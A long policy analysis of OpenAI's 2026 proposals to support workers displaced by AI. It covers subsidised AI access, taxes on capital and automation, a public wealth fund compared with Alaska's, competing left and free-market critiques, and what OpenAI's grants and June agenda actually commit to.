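As part of the broadband program, 20 internet companies also agreed in 2022 to sell eligible households a fast connection for no more than $30 a month, which the subsidy covered in full. Congress could likewise require any company that accepts AI vouchers to offer a plan that costs no more than the voucher.

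People with poor internet connections can make only limited use of AI. Pew estimates that about one in six American adults has a smartphone but no home broadband. South Korea will let people reach its AI agents by phone call and text message (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). Calls and texts work well for asking about a benefit but badly for preparing a client's accounts. If the price of the $20 AI service fell to $1.54 a month, a $30 broadband connection would cost nearly 20 times as much. Restoring the broadband subsidy might then widen access to AI more than paying for AI subscriptions would.

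### Privacy and advertising

A bookkeeper who has just lost a job might ask an AI system about debt, about depression, or about whether a weekend of freelance work will reduce their unemployment benefits. All of these questions are valuable to advertisers, and the benefits office would be interested in the one about freelance work.

When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers. But OpenAI can change that policy, and people who can't afford the paid service have the least power to refuse new terms. A public contract could forbid companies from targeting ads using conversations or training models on them without consent.

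If a state's AI agent helps people claim benefits, investigators should need a court order to read the conversations. Otherwise, honest claimants may avoid asking about rules they don't understand and break them by mistake.

AI agents that act for people raise a further problem of who is responsible for their mistakes. SK Telecom plans a phone-based agent, KT one for public services and Kakao one for personal finance. Nam (2026), in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*, reports concerns about accountability, identity checks and personal data. If a free service's agent files the wrong tax form and liability is unclear, the user could have to pay the penalty.

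### Who would teach people to use it

OpenAI includes training in the Right to AI and already offers some for free. OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* reports that the company's online instruction has "engaged" about 3.5 million people. That figure could include anyone who opened a lesson, so it is a poor measure of how many learned to do something new. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) invited local nonprofits to apply for grants to explore practical uses of AI with the people they serve.

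Libraries are a natural place to teach people to use AI because they have computers, staff and visitors who need help. The United States has about 17,000 public library buildings, counting branches. Employing a full-time AI instructor in each, at $70,000 a year including benefits, would cost about $1.2 billion annually. That is less than 2 percent of the cost of buying every adult a $20-a-month subscription. The instructors would help the older and less educated people who use AI least.

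Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, written by a librarian, welcomes OpenAI's mention of libraries but objects that libraries would only distribute AI, with no say in how it is governed. Libraries could get some influence by buying together, because a national consortium that compared products and negotiated privacy terms would have much more bargaining power than a single branch.

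### Helping workers start businesses

OpenAI's AI-first entrepreneurs idea is closely related to the Right to AI, because the workers it helps would rely on AI to handle the overhead of a new company. The "startup-in-a-box" package that The Decoder describes includes micro-grants, but OpenAI doesn't say how large they would be. A $5,000 grant, for example, would be used up by about half a year of single health coverage at the average employer-plan premium.

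OpenAI reports that at least 4 million Americans have used ChatGPT to help run, start or plan a business. That figure includes people who are only planning a business, which is much easier than earning a living from one. OpenAI also notes that Americans have filed more business applications since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but most of the increase came earlier, when applications rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021.

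Earlier programs give reason for caution. *Behind the GATE Experiment* (2015), by Robert Fairlie, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, examines a federal experiment that offered free training to a randomly chosen group of the more than 4,000 applicants who wanted to start or improve a business. The training raised business ownership in the short run, especially among people who were unemployed when they applied, but the researchers found no lasting effect on ownership or earnings.

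Large grants can achieve more than advice. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), David McKenzie studied a Nigerian business-plan competition that awarded grants of about $50,000 each. Three years later, winners who had applied to start a new firm were 37 percentage points more likely to be running one than similar applicants who had lost. But those grants were about ten times as large as a $5,000 micro-grant, and the organizers had first selected applicants with promising plans.

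AI advice may help strong businesses more than weak ones. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor based on GPT-4, a model from 2023. They found no clear effect on average, but owners who were doing well before the trial improved their results by about 15 percent. Those who were struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Today's models are much better, but struggling businesses may still need customers more than advice.

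Income support is probably the most useful thing to add. Federal law already lets states pay a weekly allowance to some unemployed people while they set up a business, without requiring them to look for a job, but only a handful of states do. The $60,000 bookkeeper could use such an allowance to build a practice before the savings ran out. The bookkeeper would do better selling something clients can't easily get from the same AI, such as advice on a difficult tax dispute, than selling cheaper invoice processing.

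### Whether the idea mainly promotes OpenAI's product

A public guarantee of AI access would create customers for OpenAI, which is proposing it. If half the people in the $62.4 billion program chose ChatGPT, the company would take in $31.2 billion a year.

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, calls the entrepreneur idea "a product pitch, not a policy." Salvaggio also points out that OpenAI goes straight from discussing help for underserved communities to asking governments to speed up the energy infrastructure AI needs, although data centers often burden such communities. OpenAI also lobbied against SB 1047, the California bill that would have created CalCompute. The bill was mainly about AI safety, so OpenAI may not have objected to public computing, but its opposition still helped block a public alternative.

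Some free-market critics object to the proposal for a different reason. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* criticizes its "unnerving caretaker attitude" and warns that government support could favor a few dominant firms. Falling prices strengthen this objection, since the market may soon provide baseline access to AI without a subsidy.

The best reply is that a policy can benefit both a company and the public, just as rural electrification helped appliance makers as well as farmers. Gardels expects technology companies to serve their own interests but thinks OpenAI's ideas deserve serious attention because governments have offered so few of their own. A government can also provide access without buying from OpenAI. South Korea, for example, prefers domestic models. Data Leverage's *"People First" Policy Ideas that Complement Each Other* adds that people who understand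 AI will choose products more carefully, so OpenAI could lose customers.

OpenAI has also endorsed conditions that would limit its advantage. It wants people to be able to switch providers and take their data with them, and in September 2026 it extended this to the workflows they have built with agents. Any public contract should include these terms from the start. A good test of OpenAI's intentions would be whether it supports these terms when its own customers want to leave.

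OpenAI is funding some of the work to turn the Right to AI into a detailed plan. One of its August 2026 grants went to the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, to develop a practical framework. Another went to IMPA, a Brazilian mathematics institute, whose project includes a public evaluation of the idea. Both organizations are independent, but governments should also get advice from researchers OpenAI doesn't fund.

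### Whether access protects a displaced worker

Sherwood News noticed a tension in OpenAI's view that everyone should have a right to a technology that may take many of their jobs. If the bookkeeper loses their job because their employer automates invoice processing, a free subscription to the same AI won't bring the job back.

Access to AI can give workers little protection against losing work to it. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than those in less affected occupations. Both freelancers and their clients could use ChatGPT for free. Freelancers with the best records were no better protected.

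Access is more valuable to people whose work AI assists. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, the least experienced agents improved most, and they still had jobs where they could use the tool. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), an analysis for the Korea Economic Institute of America, makes a similar point about AI for All. A government can provide access, but whether people benefit depends on how AI affects their work and how others use it to make decisions about them.

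AI can also help a displaced worker look for a job. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton, reports an experiment with nearly half a million people on an online labor market. Those randomly offered automated writing help were 8 percent more likely to be hired. As with training, part of that advantage would disappear if every applicant had the same help. An AI subscription would be useful to the bookkeeper alongside unemployment benefits of $450 a week, but it would be a very poor substitute for them.

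## Paying for the proposals in a market economy

A modest version of the public programs OpenAI proposes would cost about $52 billion a year. The total consists of $46.1 billion to raise the share of unemployed people who receive unemployment insurance to half, $2.3 billion for wage insurance, $2.7 billion for nursing courses for 50,000 new students a year, and $1.2 billion for an AI instructor in every public library.

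Quartz describes OpenAI's paper as a mix of progressive and free-market proposals. Companies that build or use AI would stay privately owned and keep deciding what to charge and whom to hire. The government would tax more of what their owners earn and might also invest on the public's behalf.

### Laws, subsidies and volunteers

OpenAI's ideas for workers differ in how much they depend on private companies.

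| How the money moves | Proposals | If companies don't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| By law | Unemployment insurance, automatic extra support, payments to caregivers | Workers still get paid |
| Through subsidies for private choices | Training vouchers, small business grants, affordable AI, tax credits for keeping staff | Some of the money goes unused |
| By volunteering | Efficiency dividends, worker voice | Workers get nothing |

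Portable benefits could go in any row, depending on whether Congress requires contributions, subsidizes them or leaves them to companies. The Public Wealth Fund could also go in more than one row, because a law might set the payments to citizens while AI companies voluntarily provided some of the starting money.

Most of the $52 billion is for unemployment insurance, a transfer required by law. Companies can't opt out of it, so Congress has to decide whom to tax.

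### OpenAI's tax menu

OpenAI suggests relying more on taxes on capital, meaning the income people get from owning things. CFO Dive quotes its four options:

- "higher taxes on capital gains at the top," which would fall on wealthy people's profits from selling assets such as shares
- higher taxes on corporate income
- "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns"
- "taxes related to automated labor"

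OpenAI would pair higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income with tax credits for firms that "retain, retrain, and invest in workers."

The paper gives no tax rates. Fortune (2026) calls the missing corporate tax rate a "diplomatic omission" and notes that a proposal to tax investors' unrealized gains helped push the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to back Donald Trump in 2024.

Axios notes that the top federal tax rate is 20 percent on capital gains and 37 percent on labor income. Congress cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2017. Lower taxes on capital are supposed to encourage investment and growth. OpenAI is planning for an economy that grows quickly but pays workers a smaller share.

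### When $100 billion moves from wages to profits

Suppose AI replaces 1.67 million bookkeepers who earn $60,000 each, so that $100 billion in wages becomes profit. Their employers also save $7.65 billion in payroll tax, which brings the extra profit to $107.65 billion. Assume that:

- the bookkeepers are single, have no other income and find no new work that year
- companies keep their prices the same, spend nothing extra on AI and pay the full 21 percent corporate tax
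- companies pay out all the remaining profit as dividends
- a quarter of the dividends go to taxable shareholders, who pay 23.8 percent (the 20 percent top rate plus a 3.8 percent tax on investment income)

The last assumption matters because retirement accounts, charities and foreigners own most American shares. Steven Rosenthal and Lydia Austin estimated in *The Dwindling Taxable Share of U.S. Corporate Stock* (2016) that taxable accounts held about 24 percent of them.

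The second column of the table shows what would happen if the $100 billion came instead from the highest salaries, such as the part of a senior engineer's pay above about $640,000.

| Change in federal revenue | Bookkeepers' wages | Top salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security payroll tax | −$12.4 billion | $0 |
| Medicare payroll tax | −$2.9 billion | −$3.8 billion |
| Income tax on wages | −$8.4 billion | −$37.0 billion |
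| Corporate tax | +$22.6 billion | +$21.3 billion |
| Tax on dividends | +$5.1 billion | +$4.8 billion |
| Total | +$4.0 billion | −$14.7 billion |

Replacing the bookkeepers would slightly raise total revenue but cost Social Security $12.4 billion, about 1 percent of its payroll tax income. Cutting top salaries would cost the government as a whole $14.7 billion, but Social Security would lose nothing because its tax applies only to earnings up to $184,500.

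The $4 billion gain would become a loss of about $9.8 billion if employers paid half their savings to an AI developer with no taxable profit, though the developer's suppliers and staff would pay tax on some of that money. Spending would also rise, by $19.5 billion if all 1.67 million bookkeepers drew benefits of $450 a week for 26 weeks. Mass layoffs might therefore strain the budget more through higher spending than through lost taxes.

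### Social Security, Medicaid and food aid

According to InvestmentNews, OpenAI warns that the shift from wages to profits could erode the tax base that funds "Social Security, Medicaid, SNAP, and housing assistance." (SNAP is the main federal food aid program.) The warning applies much more to Social Security than to the other three programs.

Medicaid and SNAP depend on general revenue, not payroll tax. In the bookkeeper example, general revenue from income and corporate tax rises by $19.3 billion, while the Social Security and Medicare funds lose $15.3 billion. When top salaries fall instead, general revenue drops by $10.9 billion. OpenAI's warning about Medicaid and SNAP could therefore prove right, depending on whose wages AI replaces and how much tax companies actually pay. States also fund part of Medicaid, and many of them rely on taxes on wages and spending.

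Social Security has less room to absorb a loss. Official projections show its retirement fund running out of reserves in the early 2030s, after which the law would allow it to pay only about three-quarters of promised benefits. Congress could transfer general revenue to the fund, as it did when it temporarily cut the payroll tax in 2011 and 2012. If AI sharply increased profits, such transfers would be a simple way to give Social Security a share of them. But they would also weaken the link between what workers pay in and what they get back, and that link has helped protect the program politically.

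### How much the taxes could raise

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that each percentage point added to the corporate tax rate would raise about $136 billion over ten years. At that rate, paying for the package, which costs $52 billion a year, would take a little under four points. The corporate rate would rise to about 25 percent, compared with 35 percent before 2018. Workers would bear some of the cost, because lower investment tends to hold down wages. The budget office usually assumes they bear about a quarter.

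Higher capital gains taxes are less dependable, because investors owe them only when they sell. Someone who bought AI shares for $2 million and sells them for $10 million owes about $1.9 million. If that person dies still holding the shares, the heirs can sell them at once and owe no capital gains tax on the $8 million gain. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that raising the top rate to 39.6 percent would reduce revenue by $33 billion over ten years because people would sell less. It estimated that also ending the break for heirs would instead raise revenue by $113 billion. OpenAI's summary of its tax ideas doesn't mention this break.

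A tax on "sustained AI-driven returns" could work like the excess-profits taxes that the United States used during both world wars and the Korean War. For example, a company might owe nothing extra until its profits averaged more than 10 percent of its investment over five years. A developer that had invested $100 billion and earned $30 billion a year would owe the tax on $20 billion a year. This kind of tax does little to deter ordinary investments, which don't earn that much.

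It is much harder to decide which returns come from AI. A bank that replaces its bookkeepers with AI may gain more than the company that sold it the software. Congress could avoid the question by taxing all unusually high profits, but that tax would also apply to a drug company with a successful new medicine.

### Taxing automation

The case for taxing automation is that American tax law already favors machines over workers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), estimated that the effective tax rate was 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. A firm might therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no more productive. They calculated that a better-balanced tax system, mostly achieved by taxing labor less and capital more, would raise employment by about 4 percent.

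Economists who have studied taxes on robots usually recommend low or temporary ones. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimated the best rate at 1 to 3.7 percent. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded that a tax makes sense while workers too old to change occupation are still in the labor force, and should fall to zero once they retire.

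A tax on AI spending as low as 3.7 percent would not save a bookkeeper's job. If a firm spends $5,000 a year on AI that does the work of a $60,000 bookkeeper, the tax adds $185. The tax could still raise money for benefits, but firms that use AI to help their staff would pay it too.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, which the seller would collect from the customer. The government wouldn't have to decide which machines count as robots or which layoffs AI caused. But the price of AI is falling so fast that the surcharge would be hard to set. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 and the tax is 10 cents. If the price fell by a factor of 13 in a year, the tax would be 30 percent higher than the price. A tax of 10 percent of the price would avoid this problem, but its revenue would fall with prices unless people used much more AI. Large companies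 could avoid either tax by running freely available models on their own computers.

Anthropic lists automation taxes among policy ideas from outside researchers, but only for a future in which many workers lose their jobs. It doesn't necessarily endorse them.

### Paying firms to keep their staff

OpenAI compares its credits for keeping and retraining workers to the existing tax credit for research and development. The comparison is useful because the research credit mostly rewards spending above a baseline, so companies get less for what they would have done anyway.

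A credit on all wages would waste most of its money. Suppose AI lets a firm with ten bookkeepers manage with eight. Dismissing two saves $129,180 a year, including payroll tax. A 10 percent wage credit would give the firm $12,000 for keeping them, far less than it would save by dismissing them. It would also give the firm $48,000 for the eight it would have kept anyway.

Congress tried a similar policy, the Employee Retention Credit, during the pandemic. It expected the credit to cost about $55 billion, but claims passed $200 billion. In 2023 the IRS temporarily stopped processing new claims because so many looked ineligible.

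A credit for retraining is more likely to work. If a course costs $8,000 and the government pays half, an employer that needs a payroll specialist may decide to train one of the two bookkeepers instead of hiring an outsider. The government should probably pay the credit only if the worker is still employed a year later.

### How the Public Wealth Fund would work

A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments. OpenAI's version would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth.

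1. **Seeding:** OpenAI leaves governments and AI companies to agree on where the starting money would come from.
2. **Investing:** The fund could buy long-term assets in both AI companies and other businesses that use AI.
3. **Paying out:** The returns could go directly to citizens, "regardless of their starting wealth or access to capital," as The Decoder quotes the paper.

OpenAI doesn't specify the size of the fund, who would manage it, whether it would vote its shares or what it would pay in a year when markets fell. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would contribute part of the starting money, but OpenAI doesn't commit to any amount.

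A fund can usually pay out about 4 percent of its value each year without shrinking over the long run. The table shows how much each of 260 million adults would receive per year at that rate.

| Size of fund | Yearly payout | Per adult each year | Per adult each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $40 billion | $154 | $13 |
| $7 trillion | $280 billion | $1,077 | $90 |
| $78 trillion | $3.12 trillion | $12,000 | $1,000 |

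A fund that paid $1,000 a month would need to be worth more than the American stock market, which was worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. Even a $1 trillion fund would take about 14 years to build if Congress put in $50 billion a year and the investments earned 5 percent above inflation. Handing out the $50 billion each year instead would give every adult $192 a year immediately, but the payments would end when the contributions stopped.

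Borrowing the money would be quicker but riskier. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent, it would owe $40 billion a year in interest, the same amount the fund would pay out. The government would gain only if the investments earned more than the interest, and taxpayers would cover any shortfall.

Trammell and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, compare ways a government could distribute money after AGI, leaving aside how it would raise that money. It helps to separate those questions here too, because Congress could put the revenue from new taxes into a fund or spend it immediately on unemployment insurance. A displaced bookkeeper would gain far more from a $450 weekly unemployment benefit than from a $13 monthly payment from the fund.

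### What Alaska's fund shows

The Next Web compares OpenAI's idea to Alaska's Permanent Fund. Alaskans voted in 1976 to save at least a quarter of certain state revenues from oil and minerals, and the state has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. In 2025 the fund was worth more than $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 for each of the state's 740,000 people. A national fund of the same size per person would hold about $37 trillion.

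Alaska could start its fund cheaply because the state owned much of the land where companies found oil. The federal government doesn't own OpenAI or Google, so it would have to tax their owners, buy shares or persuade the companies to donate some.

Alaska's dividend is popular. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend hadn't reduced overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The payments are much smaller than a salary, so a $12,000 dividend could have a larger effect.

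Alaska's experience also shows that a state can keep a fund without sharing its returns as promised. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half the money for dividends. The state's Supreme Court ruled the following year that dividends compete for funding with everything else in the budget. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025, so Alaskans can't plan around it as they could around a pension. Congress might likewise use a national fund to cover a budget deficit, especially during a downturn, when displaced workers would most need the payments.

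Other countries, including Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, have begun to include AI-focused wealth funds in their long-term plans, according to Fortune (2026).

### Who would own and control AI

Critics on the left object that OpenAI's proposals would share some of AI's profits without changing who controls AI. Joe Wilkins, writing for Futurism, sums up the paper as a powerful corporation arguing that the best way to help the poorest is to let the richest do as they like. His summary overlooks the proposed tax increases, which would fall mainly on the rich. The complaint about control is stronger, because the fund OpenAI proposes could own shares in every AI company and still have no influence over what those companies build or whose jobs they automate.

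Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund that would give the public much more power. According to *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, the fund would take half the stock of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on their boards, so that it could block harmful decisions. The post supports both aims but favors a different policy.

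LPE Project, which publishes left-leaning legal scholars, suggests collecting the stake as a tax that companies pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public trust. The company would keep all its cash, but its existing owners would own half of the company instead of all of it. LPE Project argues that this is constitutional because in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

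Sanders' stake would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. At a 4 percent payout, each adult would get about $90 a month. The trust might have to sell shares to pay this, since young AI companies rarely pay dividends. If their valuations halved, the payment would also have to halve, or the trust would shrink.

Public ownership on this scale would also give the government a conflict of interest. Elected officials would know that a safety rule delaying a new model could reduce every citizen's dividend. A small, broad fund like the one OpenAI describes would have less of this problem because most of its income would come from other companies. Congress could also keep the roles separate by controlling AI companies through laws and using the fund only to share their returns.

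### Whether higher taxes would discourage investment

Free-market critics think OpenAI's proposals would damage the growth the company wants to share. Nicastro calls its ideas "old" and "failed," citing Cato Institute research that links higher corporate taxes with less research spending and fewer patents. He also argues that higher capital gains taxes would discourage investment in startups.

The evidence partly supports Nicastro. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (2024), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, estimated that the 2017 tax law increased corporate investment by about 11 percent. But the extra growth replaced only a small part of the lost revenue. The paper also found that letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately produced more investment per dollar than cutting the tax rate. Congress could therefore raise the rate,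 keep the deduction, and lose less investment than Nicastro fears.

Taxes on shareholders may matter less to large companies. In *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy* (2015), Danny Yagan studied the large 2003 dividend tax cut and found no effect on corporate investment. The study provides little evidence about startups, which depend more on new money from investors.

Nicastro distrusts a government-run fund because of state and local pension debts, which total $1.48 trillion. Those debts arose mainly because governments promised fixed benefits without putting in enough money. A fund that pays out a share of whatever it has can't build up that kind of debt, but politicians could still steer its investments toward favored companies.

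Faster growth would help pay for the programs, though perhaps less than it seems. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider a future in which AI raises annual productivity growth in most of the private economy from 1.1 to 1.6 percent and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, the economy would be 16 percent larger than otherwise, and federal debt would be 39 percentage points below the officially projected 175 percent of annual national income.

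Only two of those 39 points would come from higher revenue as a share of the economy. Thirty would come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Retirees' Social Security payments rise with prices, for example, so they would fall behind workers' wages. If Congress let benefits and public services keep pace, much of the saving would disappear. A government can't count on that saving and also expand the safety net.

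Their most extreme scenario is closer to OpenAI's worry. In it, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year, the number of workers falls by 6 percent and all the gains go to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. A government that relied on taxing wages would collect little of the increase in income.

### Bruenig's case for ordinary welfare programs

Matt Bruenig, who writes about the welfare state from the left, thinks the search for special AI policies is a mistake. He first made the argument in March, before OpenAI published its paper, in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026). He points out that Americans already move from work to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and that most people at any given time have no job because they are children, retired, ill or caring for someone. Rich countries know how to support them through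 generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, child care, education and health care that don't depend on having a job.

Bruenig also doubts that a few AI companies will collect most of the national income. In March, one online service let customers switch among 650 models, some free to download and nearly as good as the best. With that much competition, no developer could charge far more than its costs for long. If he is wrong, he would use targeted corporate taxes and more public ownership, so he doesn't oppose everything in OpenAI's paper.

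But cheap AI wouldn't necessarily prevent inequality. If the accounting firm pays almost nothing for software that replaces two bookkeepers, its owners or customers get the $120,000, no matter which company made the model. A general tax on profits would therefore be more useful than a tax on AI developers.

Bruenig's approach would help a displaced bookkeeper more than most of OpenAI's ideas would, because it includes health insurance that continues after a layoff. It would also cost far more than $52 billion a year. European welfare states raise much of their money from broad consumption taxes, which OpenAI's proposals do not include. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that a 5 percent consumption tax on most goods and services would raise roughly $3 trillion over ten years. Owners of capital would pay it when they spent their profits, but so would low-income families, who spend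 nearly everything they earn. Cash payments to those families could more than offset what they paid in tax.

Public opinion may be a bigger obstacle than policy design. Bruenig cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 percent preferred direct income support. A special tax on those who profit from AI had 49 percent support.

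### How Google DeepMind's economists compare the options

Jacobs and Imas, economists at Google DeepMind, rate eleven such policies on four criteria: how much power they give people, how well they protect living standards, how durable they are across different futures and how feasible they are. Their essay appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes work on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's essays don't represent Google's official view.

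A proposal that does well on one criterion can do poorly on another. Unemployment insurance is feasible because it already exists, but it does little for people whose occupation has disappeared. A large wealth fund would be valuable if most income went to capital, but it would take decades to build and would give people little power unless they had a say in how it voted its shares.

In a research paper with the same title, Jacobs and Imas assess 24 policies across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that needs almost no human labor. Several software agents evaluated each policy, so the results are closer to structured judgments than to measurements. Jacobs and Imas recommend starting with a negative income tax, a payment that is highest for people with no income and shrinks as they earn more, and adding targeted industrial policy. They call this a "least regret" strategy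 because it should be useful whichever scenario occurs.

Suppose the payment is $12,000 a year for someone with no income and falls by 30 cents for each dollar earned. A displaced bookkeeper would get $12,000 while out of work and $1,530 if she became a home aide earning $34,900. Anyone earning $40,000 or more would get nothing. The program would cost much less than the $3.12 trillion needed to give every adult $1,000 a month, and freelancers and new graduates would qualify without a record of past wages.

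The payment would discourage some work, because an aide who earned an extra $100 would lose $30 of it and also pay tax. In four federal experiments between 1968 and 1982, which mostly reduced payments more steeply, husbands worked about 5 percent fewer hours and wives about 20 percent fewer, according to Philip Robins' *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments* (1985).

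Timing would be the main practical difficulty. American tax returns cover a calendar year, so a bookkeeper who lost a job in March might wait until the following spring for a payment based on that year's income. Britain adjusts its main welfare payment monthly, using the earnings that employers report each payday. American employers report each worker's wages to the states only once a quarter, and freelancers' clients generally report their payments only once a year.

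## Checking whether the proposals have moved toward law

Eight months after OpenAI published its paper, none of its seven ideas for workers has become federal law. Eight months is a short time for Congress, so a fairer test is how hard OpenAI has pushed for the ideas and what lawmakers have done for their own reasons.

Publishing an idea costs a company very little. Funding a study costs more and may supply the rates and thresholds that the idea lacks, but the company can ignore the results. Endorsing a bill is a bigger commitment because the company publicly accepts the specific duties and costs in it. Spending on lobbyists or elections shows which policies a company most wants to pass or stop. Displaced workers can receive money from a proposal only if it is enacted into law and funded.

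Lobbying is hard to trace to a single proposal. Companies that lobby Congress file a report every quarter with their total lobbying spending and the bills they discussed, but they don't have to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. If OpenAI listed Senator Wyden's unemployment insurance bill, readers still wouldn't know whether it wanted the bill to pass.

The table separates OpenAI's actions from those of American lawmakers, because a law can pass without OpenAI's help. Utah's portable benefits law, for example, is three years older than the paper.

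| Proposal | Furthest OpenAI has gone | Furthest American lawmakers have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Portable benefits | Funded study | Laws in at least six states, for voluntary accounts |
| Adaptive safety nets | Funded studies | Bill in Congress to set minimum unemployment benefits |
| Human-centered work | Published idea | Bill in Congress on paid family leave |
| Worker voice | Published idea | State laws on AI in firing and layoffs, with no right to a say |
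| Efficiency dividends | Funded study, mainly on Europe | A 2024 bill for a 32-hour week, which lapsed |
| Right to AI | Funded studies | A California law to plan public computing |
| AI-first entrepreneurs | Published idea | Older allowances in a few states for unemployed people starting a business |

OpenAI has come closest to endorsing a bill for workers with its support for the Workforce Transparency Act, which would collect data on how people use AI at work. The bill wouldn't provide any payments, but the data could improve later policies.

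The Right to AI is partly an exception to this scale, because OpenAI already provides some access without a law, through the free version of ChatGPT.

### What the grants have paid for

In April, OpenAI promised to offer research grants and fellowships, collect feedback by email, and hold discussions at a new OpenAI Workshop in Washington, due to open in May. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox.

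OpenAI kept its promise on grants. On 17 August it awarded 14 projects a total of $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits. The August announcement doesn't mention the workshop, and it lists grants to organizations but no fellowships for individuals.

Seven of the 14 projects concern support for workers or ways to pay for it.

| Recipient | What it will study | Planned result |
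|---|---|---|
| Progressive Policy Institute | Benefits attached to the person | A prototype insurance scheme and a list of the legal changes it needs |
| American Enterprise Institute and Urban Institute | Low, moderate and high disruption to jobs | Policy plans tied to measurable warning signs |
| Centre for European Policy Studies | Who gets the productivity gains from AI | A policy study and a workshop |
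| European Centre for International Political Economy | A Right to AI and wider ownership of assets | A report and a public webinar |
| Tax Foundation | How AI could change tax revenue | A white paper that assesses tax options |
| Windfall Trust | Taxes, jobs and welfare under different AI scenarios | Public summaries from working groups in several regions |
| Nanyang Technological University | How households respond to government payments | A simulation tested against past policies |

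The Progressive Policy Institute's project may be the most useful for a displaced worker. It will design "livelihood insurance" that starts paying after broad changes in an occupation. In the earlier example, where AI removes 800,000 jobs from one occupation, the insurance could pay even if national unemployment barely changed. The institute will have to decide how large a change should trigger payments and how to avoid false alarms in small occupations.

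OpenAI's paper also doesn't set thresholds for extra support. The joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute addresses this gap. They plan to connect observable signs of disruption to particular policies.

The remaining grants have little to do with workers' benefits. Four cover state energy policy, mathematics research in Brazil, patient records in São Paulo and oversight by South Korea's parliament. Three others are security projects on self-improving AI, biological risks and training for national security staff. None of the 14 projects is mainly about worker voice, care jobs or help for new entrepreneurs.

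Research funded by OpenAI may still criticize the company's proposals. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), applicants could propose to "develop, evaluate, or challenge" its ideas. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, noted that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. The Tax Foundation, which tends to favor lower taxes on investment, could well conclude that some of OpenAI's tax ideas are harmful. However, OpenAI chose which questions to fund, and a group that hopes for another grant has a reason to soften its criticism.

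So far, the grants show that OpenAI has paid for work on its ideas, but not whether those ideas would work. The projects should finish around February 2027, and their results would be most useful to Congress if they included contribution rates, eligibility rules and costs.

### What the June agenda supports

On 3 June OpenAI published a policy agenda covering the areas where it was most active. The agenda's language is much firmer on some policies than on others.

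OpenAI says it supports policies that make useful AI affordable and train people to use it. It also supports programs that help small businesses adopt AI, regional hubs that connect employers with colleges and unions, and better data on how AI is changing work. These policies would help workers adapt, and most would also bring OpenAI more users.

Portable benefits, tax changes, public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets appear only at the end of the workforce section. OpenAI says there that it is "committed to working with policymakers to develop and implement" a more ambitious agenda that "contemplates" all four. It promises some effort but doesn't say whether it would support a compulsory contribution to portable accounts, a federal minimum for unemployment benefits or a higher corporate tax rate.

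OpenAI names no bill, tax rate or benefit level in the agenda's section on workers. It is much more specific about safety and energy. It names state safety laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois, and it wants a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test the most capable models. It also wants state energy regulators to make data centers pay the extra costs they create.

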